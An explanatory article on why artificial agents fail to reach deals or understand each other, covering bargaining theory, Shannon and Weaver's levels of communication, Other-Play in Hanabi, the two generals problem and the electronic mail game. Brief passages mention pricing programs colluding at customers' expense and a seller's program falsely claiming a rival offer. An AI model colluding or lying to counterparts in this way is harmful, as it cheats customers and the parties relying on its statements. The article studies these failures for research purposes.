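# Miscommunication and bargaining failure between artificial agents

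## What are bargaining failure and miscommunication between artificial agents?

An artificial agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation (its *principal*). *Bargaining failure* is an outcome that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. *Miscommunication* occurs when the receiver understands a message differently from how the sender meant it, and the difference is large enough to change what somebody does. Economists, linguists and engineers developed most of the theory to study people, firms and telephone lines. AI researchers took it up when it became likely that programs from different makers would trade, negotiate and share roads with one another.

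### A sale between two programs

Suppose a seller's program is offering a used printing press and will accept no less than 50, while a buyer's program will pay no more than 80. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 50 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*. The two gains always add up to 30, and any price between the limits leaves both principals better off than no sale. If the programs don't reach a deal, each side gains nothing. This no-deal result is called the *disagreement point*, and it changes if another supplier offers the buyer the same press at 70. The buyer can then gain 10 by walking away and has no reason to pay more than 70, so the range of workable prices shrinks to between 50 and 70.

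A situation with several mutually beneficial outcomes, over which the parties have conflicting preferences, is a *bargaining problem*. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, credit the term to the economist Thomas Schelling and give it a stricter form: a game with more than one Pareto-optimal equilibrium, where the principals have conflicting preferences over these equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no player can improve on by changing course alone. If both programs must name a price at the same moment, and the sale goes through only when the prices match, then every price between 50 and 80 is an equilibrium, because whoever departs from it loses the sale. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no change can make one party better off without making another worse off. All of these prices pass that test too,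 since a move from 60 to 65 hands the seller 5 and takes 5 from the buyer. The test rules out a missed sale, but it cannot pick a price. (Economists have rules that can, known as welfare functions, and reasonable ones give different answers.)

A missed sale is the simplest kind of bargaining failure, but a deal that takes too long is also a failure. Suppose the two programs haggle for so long that each principal pays 5 in fees before they settle at 65. Each principal ends with 10, but would have had 15 if the programs had agreed on the same price on the first day.

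In a pure coordination problem, by contrast, the parties do not care which of the good outcomes they get, as long as they get the same one. A common example is choosing whether everyone drives on the left or the right. Stastny and colleagues observe that experiments on cooperation between learning agents have mostly used a third kind of game, in which interests conflict but there is a single obvious way to cooperate. An agent can do well in these games without having to settle a question like the price of the press.

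So far both limits have been visible. Normally each program has only its own side's limit, 50 for the seller and 80 for the buyer. Each limit is then *private information*, which is information relevant to the deal that one party has and the other lacks. The buyer's program may write that it cannot go above 60. That message is *cheap talk*, because it costs nothing to send, the seller cannot verify it, and it does not bind the buyer. As far as the seller can tell, it might be true, since a buyer whose limit really was 60 would write the same thing.

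A *commitment* is binding. For example, the buyer's principal could deploy a program that cannot pay more than 60 and let the seller's side inspect the code. The seller must then choose between 60 and nothing, and does better to take the 60. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish "soft" devices, which penalize breaking one's word, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as this program does. Commitment also matters after the price is agreed, because fear that the buyer won't pay or that the seller will ship a broken press can stop a sale that both want. Dafoe and colleagues count government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer protection law among society's remedies for this.

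### Failing to understand and failing to agree

The press can stay unsold because the programs misread each other, or because they understand each other but seek different prices. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an essay on the work of the engineer Claude Shannon, helps to separate these causes by sorting communication problems into three levels. Level A concerns how accurately the symbols arrive, Level B how precisely they convey the sender's intended meaning, and Level C whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the way the sender wanted. Weaver wrote mainly about speech, but he allowed for a broader definition of communication that includes machines, such as tracking equipment that guides a missile towards an aeroplane.

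Shannon's mathematics belongs to Level A. If *X* is the message sent and *Y* the signal received, the conditional entropy *H*(*X* | *Y*) measures the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. When it is zero, the receiver can reconstruct the message exactly, and two programs on a modern network come very close to that. But Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, points out that Shannon took the rules of encoding and decoding as fixed and known, whereas two parties can receive the same signal perfectly and still give it different meanings. Abbaschian calls a divergence of meaning a misunderstanding only above a threshold of materiality, judged by its effect on conduct. This is close to the definition of miscommunication above and excludes harmless differences of nuance.

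One party cannot be sure it was understood just by asking the other. Weaver pointed out that if Mr. Y asks Mr. X whether he understands, and Mr. X answers that he certainly does, Mr. X may not have understood the question. Weaver thought that explanations in language already made clear by use could reduce this problem to a tolerable size, but never eliminate it.

Here are three constructed cases about the press. In the first, both programs know both limits, receive every message and read it as its sender meant it, but neither changes its offer. The seller's program holds out for 70 and the buyer's for 60, and each waits for the other to give way until the press is scrap. This is bargaining failure without miscommunication, and clearer messages would not have helped.

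Miscommunication can also occur without bargaining failure. Suppose there is a carriage charge of 10, which leaves 20 to share. The buyer's program offers 65, meaning that carriage is included. The seller's program takes carriage to be extra, accepts, ships the press and bills the buyer for 75. The buyer's program pays because 75 is still below its limit. The seller gains 15 and the buyer 5, whereas the offer as the buyer meant it would have given the seller 5 and the buyer 15. The misreading cost the buyer 10, but it is not a bargaining failure because no other contract would have been better for both.

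The same ambiguity can also prevent a sale. If the seller's program quotes 72 with carriage included, and the buyer's program reads it as 72 plus 10 for carriage, the buyer leaves, and both lose a deal that was worth 12 to the seller and 8 to the buyer. To an outside observer, this failure looks the same as the stand-off between 70 and 60, but stating whether the price included carriage would have prevented only this one.

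Level C is harder to apply to bargaining because Weaver framed it from the sender's side, and in a negotiation the receiver has goals too. A seller's program may understand an offer of 52 perfectly and reject it in the hope of getting 65. The program has not acted as the buyer wanted, but the communication has not failed. So when the receiver does not act as the sender wanted, one has to go back to Level B and check whether the meaning was lost or the receiver preferred something else.

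### Where the research comes from

Much of the recent work on these failures between AI systems goes back to a 2019 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale suffering that advanced AI might cause. In that agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton looked for technical and political ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. He drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics, formal epistemology and machine learning. He was concerned with catastrophes, including destructive conflict and coercion, which have much higher stakes than bargaining over a used printing press but the same structure.

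A year later Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a field called Cooperative AI. It deals with "horizontal" coordination between principals whose interests differ, and it takes those interests as given. They contrasted it with alignment, the "vertical" problem of getting an AI system to do what its own principal intends. They also complained that their own discipline had concentrated on other problems. Its famous successes in chess, go and two-player poker came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which leaves nothing to cooperate about. Using keywords as a rough guide, they found that around 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work went to such games, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. Yet of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, counting only how the players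 rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the abilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Their discussion of communication, which applies directly to the press, began with the easiest case, in which two individuals have the same interests, similar knowledge of the world and no limit on how much data they can exchange. Even these two need *common ground*, the background knowledge that participants presume they share. Without it, the receiver can't understand the signals. Building common ground takes effort but makes every later message easier to convey, so how much is worth building depends on the task. Scuba divers get by with a few hand signs that have exact meanings, while a full sign language is as expressive and as ambiguous as speech. Programs have mostly communicated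 as divers do, using fixed protocols for narrow purposes such as online commerce.

Channels also differ in *bandwidth*, the amount of information they can carry in a given time, and in *latency*, the delay before a message arrives. Links between servers in a data centre have far more bandwidth than human language, but latency can still constrain machines. A signal takes between three and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so NASA's Perseverance rover has to steer itself on general guidance. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow set up their hotline afterwards.

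None of this yet involves a motive to mislead. Dafoe and colleagues treat *mixed motives*, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, as a separate difficulty, and two standard games show why. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2, and one who goes for a hare gets 0 whatever the other does. The hunters can coordinate simply by talking. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is stag, so stag is also the speaker's best choice. A hunter who meant to take the hare would gain nothing by lying, since the hare yields 0 either way.

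In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. Each driver wants the other to believe that he will go straight, so he would say so whatever he planned. The other driver knows this and can pretend not to hear or believe him. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that the two can still crash however much they talk. Commitment can help when talk does not, and they cite a line of scholarship, associated with the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of war, which holds that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of problems of information or commitment.

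*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the most detailed account of the subject so far. It classifies failures between AI systems by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal. *Conflict* is a failure between agents whose goals differ but overlap. *Collusion* is undesirable cooperation, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome under mixed motives where an alternative would make one party better off without harming another. The unsold press is therefore a conflict, although nobody was hostile. Miscommunication is not a separate category because it can produce either miscoordination or conflict.

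To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to follow the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another to pull over to the left, which they describe as the Indian convention. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then, and 40 scenes is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment was meant to represent situations where drivers cannot always tell each other their convention first, so it doesn't show how well two models would coordinate if they could communicate.

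### The claim under examination

One might expect these failures to become rare between capable agents with fast, exact channels. If both sides prefer some price to no sale, failing to agree leaves both worse off, so both want to avoid it. Programs can exchange offers accurately in milliseconds, and capable ones can search through far more possible deals than a human negotiator could.

Hammond and colleagues expect that when agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. They expect general progress in communication and reasoning to solve many of the remaining problems. They do not expect the same for conflict, where they think greater capability may even make outcomes worse. They compare this to adults, who can stop children from fighting but can still come into conflict themselves.

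Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, rejects the claim. He argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev would still have had no guarantee of getting through the Cuban Missile Crisis, because skill at bargaining does not determine which of several acceptable agreements to choose, or what each side should assume about the other's secrets. He allows that many advanced agents may be reasonable enough to work out a fair procedure together and abide by it, but he doubts whether the way developers build such systems will select for that kind of reasoning.

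## Why can two systems exchange exact statements and mean different things?

An exact channel delivers the sender's symbols, but the receiver still has to interpret them. NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one team's software sent figures in imperial units to another team's software, which expected metric ones. *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013) uses the loss to illustrate what happens when engineers design parts of a system without coordinating. A better channel would not have helped, because the receiving software would still have read the figures in the wrong units.

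### What Shannon's measure leaves out

Shannon's conditional entropy, the uncertainty about a message *X* that remains once the signal *Y* has arrived, has the formula

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ *p*(*x* | *y*)

The sum runs over every pair of message *x* and signal *y*. *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the sender sends *x* and the receiver gets *y*, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is the probability that the sender sent *x*, given that the receiver got *y*. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin.

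Suppose the buyer of the printing press is equally likely to offer 60 or 70. Before any signal arrives, the seller has one bit of uncertainty about the offer. If the line turns one offer into the other a tenth of the time, a received "70" is right nine times out of ten, and the seller's remaining uncertainty, *H*(*X* | *Y*), is about 0.47 bits. On a line without errors, it is zero.

Even then, the seller's program may be unable to determine whether 70 includes tax, because the measure assumes a shared code. Shannon deliberately set such questions aside. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) quotes his remark that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

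One could apply the same formula to meanings. Abbaschian writes *M* for the meaning the sender intended and *M̂* for the one the receiver reconstructs. *H*(*M* | *M̂*) then describes the uncertainty across many exchanges, but it can't show whether a particular exchange was a misunderstanding. Suppose the buyer's program uses "net" for prices without tax and "gross" for prices with tax, and the seller's program reverses the two words. Anyone who knew about the swap could always work out the buyer's meaning from the seller's reading, so *H*(*M* | *M̂*) is zero even though the seller is always wrong. Because entropy measures how reliably one meaning predicts the other and not whether they match, Abbaschian adds a distance between the two meanings, *d*(*M*, *M̂*), and applies his threshold of materiality to that distance.

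A shared code also includes shared expectations about which messages are likely. Compression programs save space by giving likely messages short codes, and a receiver with a different table of likelihoods will unpack the same bits into something else. In *Compression without a Common Prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues observe that information theory generally assumes both ends have the same table, whereas a human speaker and listener may expect different things. They use this to explain part of the ambiguity of natural language, which has to work even when expectations differ. *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, an article on the same line of research, traces misunderstanding mainly to each side's uncertainty about what the other knows or believes.

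### A valid offer with two readings

In a constructed example, the buyer's program sends its offer for the press as a structured record. The format requires a number for "price" and a calendar date for "delivery date", and the program enters 68 and 12 March. Sales tax is 20 per cent, and the press takes five days to travel from seller to buyer.

| Field | What the buyer's program means | How the seller's program reads it | Result |
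|---|---|---|---|
| Price: 68 | Total to pay, including tax | Price before tax | An invoice for 81.60, above the buyer's limit of 80 |
| Delivery date: 12 March | The press reaches the buyer | The press leaves the seller | The press arrives on 17 March |

Both programs check the record and find it valid. The seller's program accepts, ships the press, and sends an invoice that the buyer's program has no authority to pay. If the buyer sends the press back, both sides lose a sale they could have made. At 68 with tax included, the seller would have kept about 56.67, above its limit of 50.

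A formal language fixes which strings are well formed and which conclusions follow from which statements, but not what the terms refer to. Suppose the record adds that the buyer may cancel if the press is more than two days late. Both programs can apply that rule without error and still disagree about whether the buyer may cancel, because they read "delivery date" differently and so disagree about what counts as late.

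They also leave open which act the sender is performing. The same record could be a binding offer, a quotation for information, or a question about whether such terms would be possible. Mistakes about what a speaker is reporting or doing can be deadly. Abbaschian analyses the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. In fog, the first officer of a departing aircraft radioed that they were now at takeoff. The takeoff run had begun, but the controller took the message for a position report and thought the aircraft was still waiting.

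A longer specification would fix both faults in the table, for example by naming the fields "total including tax" and "date of arrival at the buyer's premises". But the new names also need interpreting. If a press is left outside a locked gate on a Sunday, one program might record it as arrived and another might not. Juba draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate, and concludes that there is no fully general way to learn a partner's codebook. He also notes that standards bodies can fully anticipate only domains of limited scope. In practice, a specification only has to settle the differences that would change what somebody does, but its writers have to think of them in advance.

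### Labelling what a message does

In the 1990s, designers of software agents tried to make clear what act the sender of a message was performing by stating the act in the message. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, and a later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) gave each message a label such as "tell", "ask" or "request". The idea came from speech-act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle separated the words of an utterance from what the speaker does by saying them. Both languages also let the sender specify which vocabulary a message's terms came from.

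The designers defined the labels by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent that informs another of something is supposed to believe it and to intend the other to believe it too. Munindar Singh in 1998 and Michael Wooldridge in 2000 objected that an outsider cannot check whether an agent complies with this standard. If the seller's program "informs" the buyer that another customer has offered 75, the buyer cannot tell whether the program believes it, because a lying program would send the same message. The problem is worse for an agent built on a neural network, because even its makers may not be able to tell what it believes.

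An alternative is to define acts by their public consequences. If "offer" means that the sender must sell at the stated price to anyone who accepts by Friday, a marketplace can compare the record with what the sender did. This helps establish which act a message performs, but the parties still need to agree on what the price covers.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for agents from different makers, defines less about meaning than KQML or FIPA. It specifies how an agent advertises its abilities, how agents package their messages, and which states a task can pass through. Agents describe their skills largely in ordinary language, and the protocol does not define what a term such as "delivery date" refers to. One task state indicates that an agent needs more input to continue. An agent could use this state to ask what the other meant, but only if it noticed a possible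 misunderstanding.

### Conventions that only training partners share

Human designers wrote the formats discussed so far, and could in principle have checked their definitions with each other. Many artificial agents instead learn unwritten conventions by trial and error. They usually train through *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with a fixed partner. *Cross-play* tests an agent with others that were trained separately. Cross-play performance matters wherever products from different firms have to deal with each other. Dafoe and colleagues, for instance, ask whether a self-driving car could communicate well enough with another brand of driving software to travel in close convoy with it.

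Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difficulty with a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. They receive the lever's reward if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers have a reward of 1.0 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, say the fourth, and earn 1.0 every time. Another pair might settle on the seventh. Nothing in the game distinguishes these nine levers from one another, so an agent can't know which one a stranger has settled on. If two strangers have each picked one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never leads to that choice because 0.9 always looks worse than 1.0 during training.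 If all ten levers were worth 1.0, two strangers could expect only 0.1, so reducing one lever's reward to 0.9 gives them a way to earn nine times as much.

Self-play looks for the strategies π¹ and π² with the highest joint return, *J*(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues propose a different objective, which they call Other-Play:

maximise the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ

Here φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the fourth lever with the seventh. An agent that always picks the fourth lever now meets a partner whose choice is equally likely to be any of the nine, and earns 0.11 on average. An agent that picks the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, because no other lever has that payoff and so no relabelling can move it. When Hu and colleagues trained agents both ways, the Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with partners they had not trained with, while the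 self-play agents failed to coordinate with such partners.

Unlike players in the lever game, players of the card game Hanabi send each other messages. Hanabi is cooperative, with a top score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and can use a turn to give a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point, and then paired agents trained with the same method.

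| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The card-prediction task trains an agent to predict whether a card is playable or safe to discard, which ties its play more closely to the facts of the game. All four methods look equally good in the first column of scores, so a developer who tested agents only with their training partners would not have noticed a problem.

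Much of the trouble in Hanabi came from hints. One self-play agent hinted at the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, but a separately trained partner took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Under the rules, a hint identifies which cards have the named colour, and the game delivers this information without error. The agents differed over which action the hint was meant to prompt, much as two programs might differ over whether a price is an offer or an enquiry.

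Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that its designer knows how to relabel. Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours in Hanabi, but one of their agents still learned to use every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a private convention that stays the same however the colours are swapped.

They also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. The sample of people is small, and the authors call the result preliminary. Cross-play between near-copies can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent will do with a stranger.

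Two developers could both use Other-Play and still produce incompatible agents. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round lever game in which each player sees the other's first choice before choosing again. Players who happen to match in the first round can both repeat their choice in the second, or both switch. Either rule is optimal by the standard of Other-Play, but an agent that repeats will always choose a different lever from one that switches.

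Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard, and they use a method that doesn't need them. In k-level reasoning, each level of agent learns to play well with the level below, starting from a very simple player. Hu and colleagues had tried this in Hanabi and scored at most about 2.5 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels simultaneously rather than one after another, and report results competitive with other methods, including when their agents were paired with a program that imitates human play.

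A more basic limitation is that developers still have to share a convention, now about how they train their agents. Hu and colleagues prove that Other-Play is the best way to train an agent if the partner's developer uses it too.

All of these agents started without a common language. Language models start with many shared conventions because they learn from large bodies of human text. They can also use *focal points*, Schelling's term for options that stand out because of a shared background. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded focal points from their problem. The Hanabi scores are therefore not a reliable forecast for language models. But models with a common origin can still develop different conventions. In the experiment with emergency vehicles, further training gave two copies of GPT-3.5 opposite rules for pulling over.

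### Succeeding without a shared language

Goldreich and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that two parties don't need a common language if one of them can tell whether it is achieving its goal. Their standard example is a computer that has to print an image on a printer that uses an unknown format. The computer can try one format after another and check what comes out.

Their model has three parts. A *user* wants to achieve a goal, a *server* can help, and a *referee* observes the surrounding world and decides whether the user has succeeded. The user knows only that the server belongs to a large class of servers. If the user has a suitable way to check progress, a single "universal" strategy can work with every server in the class. The user starts with one interpretation of the server's messages, acts on it, and moves to the next after detecting a failure.

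The server must be *helpful*, meaning that at least one feasible strategy would achieve the goal with it. The user also needs *sensing*, a test of success or failure that it can compute from what it observes. Juba explains that a useful test must be both safe and viable. It is safe if it reports success only when the goal has been achieved, which rules out a test that always reports success. It is viable if some workable strategy will make it report success, which rules out a test that never does. For goals that the user completes once, Juba states that a compatible strategy exists if and only if such a test exists. For endless series of tasks, the test is still sufficient but not always necessary, because success there is defined to allow any finite number of failures.

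Sensing does not require the user to know the right answer in advance. In another of Juba's examples, a small computer sends a long calculation to a cloud service. The computer then obtains the full history and checks randomly chosen steps. If enough of them are consistent, it can accept the result without redoing the work.

A user may fail many times before communicating successfully. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret string of ℓ bits. A user who knows the string would find the server perfectly helpful, but one who doesn't can only guess. Goldreich and colleagues prove that for any user strategy, some string causes at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors. This minimum is about a million for 43 bits and doubles with every two extra bits. The researchers present their strategies as proofs of what is possible and advise against building them.

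Juba describes two ways to reduce the overhead. One works when the server's designer had a certain population of users in mind and the new user resembles that population. The other works when very simple strategies are enough to succeed. Both rely on knowing something about the other party beforehand, which narrows the range of partners the user might face.

Juba remarks that the theory goes from Weaver's Level A to Level C and in a sense side-steps Level B. The computer never has to establish what the printer's codes mean, as long as the page comes out right. This approach is attractive for two programs trading a printing press, but its conditions are harder to meet there, because the buyer's program can detect that an invoice is too high or a delivery is late only after the seller has shipped the press. Small trial purchases would make such mistakes cheaper, and Goldreich and colleagues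 show that trying a strategy on small cases first can help.

Bargaining also makes failure harder to interpret. A printer that produces gibberish has received the wrong format, but a seller's program may reject an offer it interpreted correctly because the price is too low. If the buyer's program treats every refusal as a misunderstanding, it will keep rewording such offers. Goldreich and colleagues extend the model to two parties that each have a goal. But sensing detects whether a party is making progress, and a refusal registers as a lack of progress whether the offer was misunderstood or too low.

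### Eleven kinds of misunderstanding

The examples so far went wrong at different points, and a remedy for one might not help with another. Abbaschian combines accounts from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and engineering, into a list of eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly cause misunderstandings, two mainly amplify existing ones, and one determines whether anyone detects and repairs them.

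| Role | Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Intent underspecification | The sender has not settled what it means |
| Generate | Common-ground overestimation | A party wrongly assumes that the other shares its knowledge |
| Generate | Perspective-taking failure | A party could take account of the other's viewpoint but uses its own |
| Generate | Encoding ambiguity | The wording allows several readings and the receiver picks the wrong one |
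| Generate | Referential misalignment | The parties connect an expression to different things |
| Generate | Presupposition mismatch | The message takes for granted something the receiver does not accept |
| Generate | Pragmatic inference failure | The receiver misses or misreads what the sender implied |
| Generate | Illocutionary force mismatch | The receiver mistakes which act the sender is performing |
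| Amplify | Channel and medium distortion | The medium removes, delays or alters information |
| Amplify | Attributional distortion | A party blames the other's character or motives for a communication problem |
| Detect | Repair failure | Nobody checks, or the check does not expose the difference |

By these definitions, the two readings of "delivery date" are a referential misalignment, because each program connects the term to a different event. In a negotiation, the amplifiers can do damage even when the initial error is small. If the buyer's program treats the invoice for 81.60 as an attempt to cheat, it may end talks that one question would have saved.

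The division into roles matters because preventing misunderstandings and catching them are separate tasks. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people in conversation stopped to repair a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. He also cites a study in which people started such repairs less often when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. An AI intermediary that writes clearly may therefore cause fewer misunderstandings but make it less likely that anyone catches the rest.

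That is an inference from research on people, and Abbaschian presents it as one. The taxonomy is a conceptual synthesis, without an experiment or measurements of how often each mechanism occurs. Abbaschian alone applied it to nine dialogues, only three of them from documented material, so nobody yet knows whether independent readers would classify the same cases the same way. The ratings of support for each mechanism also depend on which fields he searched. The rating for intent underspecification rose from moderate to high after he searched one more field.

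Researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding because someone later corrects it, so they have the least evidence about misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Abbaschian argues that identifying those cases requires a record of the exchange and independent evidence of what the sender meant. Programs can easily record every message, but evidence of meaning is harder to get unless the sender's program stored what it meant by a term such as "delivery date" before it sent the offer.

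## Can agents become sure that a message was received and understood?

An agent can catch a lost or misread message by asking the receiver to confirm it. But the confirmation is also a message, so its sender can't be sure that it arrived. This uncertainty is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when two agents must act together or not at all, because each then needs to know what the other knows, including what the other knows about what it knows.

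### Knowing what others know

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied this idea to networks of computers. In most of their analysis, a processor counts as knowing a fact, even without any awareness of it, if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the processor has observed.

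In one puzzle, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are. The first time, both answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, known that he was muddy, and answered yes. She must therefore be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about himself, so both answer yes the second time.

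Both children could already see that someone was muddy, but without their father's announcement they would have kept answering no forever. Before he spoke, Alice could not rule out that she was clean and that Bob therefore saw no mud. After he spoke, she knew that Bob knew someone was muddy. It would not have helped if the father had told each child privately.

Two levels of knowledge are enough for two muddy children, and three levels for three. Some joint actions need every level.

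### The two generals

Halpern and Moses take their main example from the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

General A sends General B a proposal to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it. A can acknowledge the confirmation, but then A has the same problem with the acknowledgment.

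Sending more messages never solves this problem. Suppose some plan did work, and choose one that needs the fewest delivered messages. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan therefore works without its last message, which contradicts our choice of a plan that needs the fewest. A plan with no messages doesn't work either, because the generals have no initial intention to attack.

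Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without it. Generals who attack only when they are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, which the messengers cannot give them, so they never attack, even if every messenger gets through.

### The electronic mail game

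Real generals would accept a small risk, and Halpern and Moses note that a plan can make it highly probable that both attack. But *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a nearly reliable channel can still be much worse than a perfect one.

Suppose the printing press weighs several tonnes, so the seller's program has to send a lorry and the buyer's program has to hire a crane to unload it. If both act and the road is open, each gains 1. A program that acts alone or when the road is closed loses 2, and a program that does nothing gets 0. The road is closed with probability 0.51, a figure borrowed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

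Only the seller's program can detect whether the road is open. If it is, the program automatically sends a message to the buyer's program. Each program then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until the network loses one. Each message is lost with probability *e*. If *e* is 0.01, the average exchange runs to 100 messages.

When a program gets no reply, there are two possible reasons. Its own last message went missing, which has probability *e*, or that message arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The probability that its own message went missing is therefore

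*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*) = 1/(2 − *e*)

With *e* at 0.01, the probability that the lost message was the program's own is 0.5025. It is slightly above half because the reply could go missing only if the program's message had arrived.

A buyer's program that has received nothing will not hire the crane, because the road is closed with a probability of about 0.99. If the seller's program has sent one message and had no reply, there is a 0.5025 probability that the buyer's program received nothing and will not hire the crane. Even if the buyer's program would certainly hire the crane after receiving the message, sending the lorry is worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so the seller's program does better to keep the lorry at home.

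The buyer's program can work this out. If it has confirmed the first message and heard nothing more, it assigns a probability of 0.5025 to its confirmation having been lost. If it was lost, the seller's program has had no reply and won't send the lorry, so hiring the crane has the same expected loss. The same reasoning applies to the seller's program after its second message, and to each program after every later message. Neither program acts even after a thousand messages, although both know that the road is open and each knows that the other knows. If both could see the road directly, acting together would be an equilibrium.

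The result depends on the payoffs. If a program lost less than 0.99 by acting alone, the first step would fail and the programs could act together. The details of the correspondence don't matter much. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of the game, found that the result still holds with more realistic timing and with larger groups whose members never all meet at once. It may also hold when players choose whether to communicate.

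### Ways around the problem

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* attributes the generals' failure to a need for common knowledge combined with a channel that can't provide it. One can therefore try to avoid the failure by settling for less than common knowledge or by improving the channel.

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) took the former approach. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone believing it that strongly, and so on without end. In the lorry example, acting is worthwhile if the other program will act with a probability of at least 2/3, since the expected payoff, *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2, is then at least zero.

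Suppose the programs switch off the confirmations. The seller's program sends one message and assigns a probability of 0.99 to its arrival, while a buyer's program that receives it is certain that it arrived. The message's arrival is then common 0.99-belief. If the buyer's program acts whenever it gets the message, sending the lorry is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97. Acting together becomes an equilibrium, although doing nothing is still one too. With automatic confirmations, the programs' common belief that the road is open can never exceed 0.4975, because each confirmation leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. The programs therefore do better with one message than with a hundred, if they agree in advance that one is enough.

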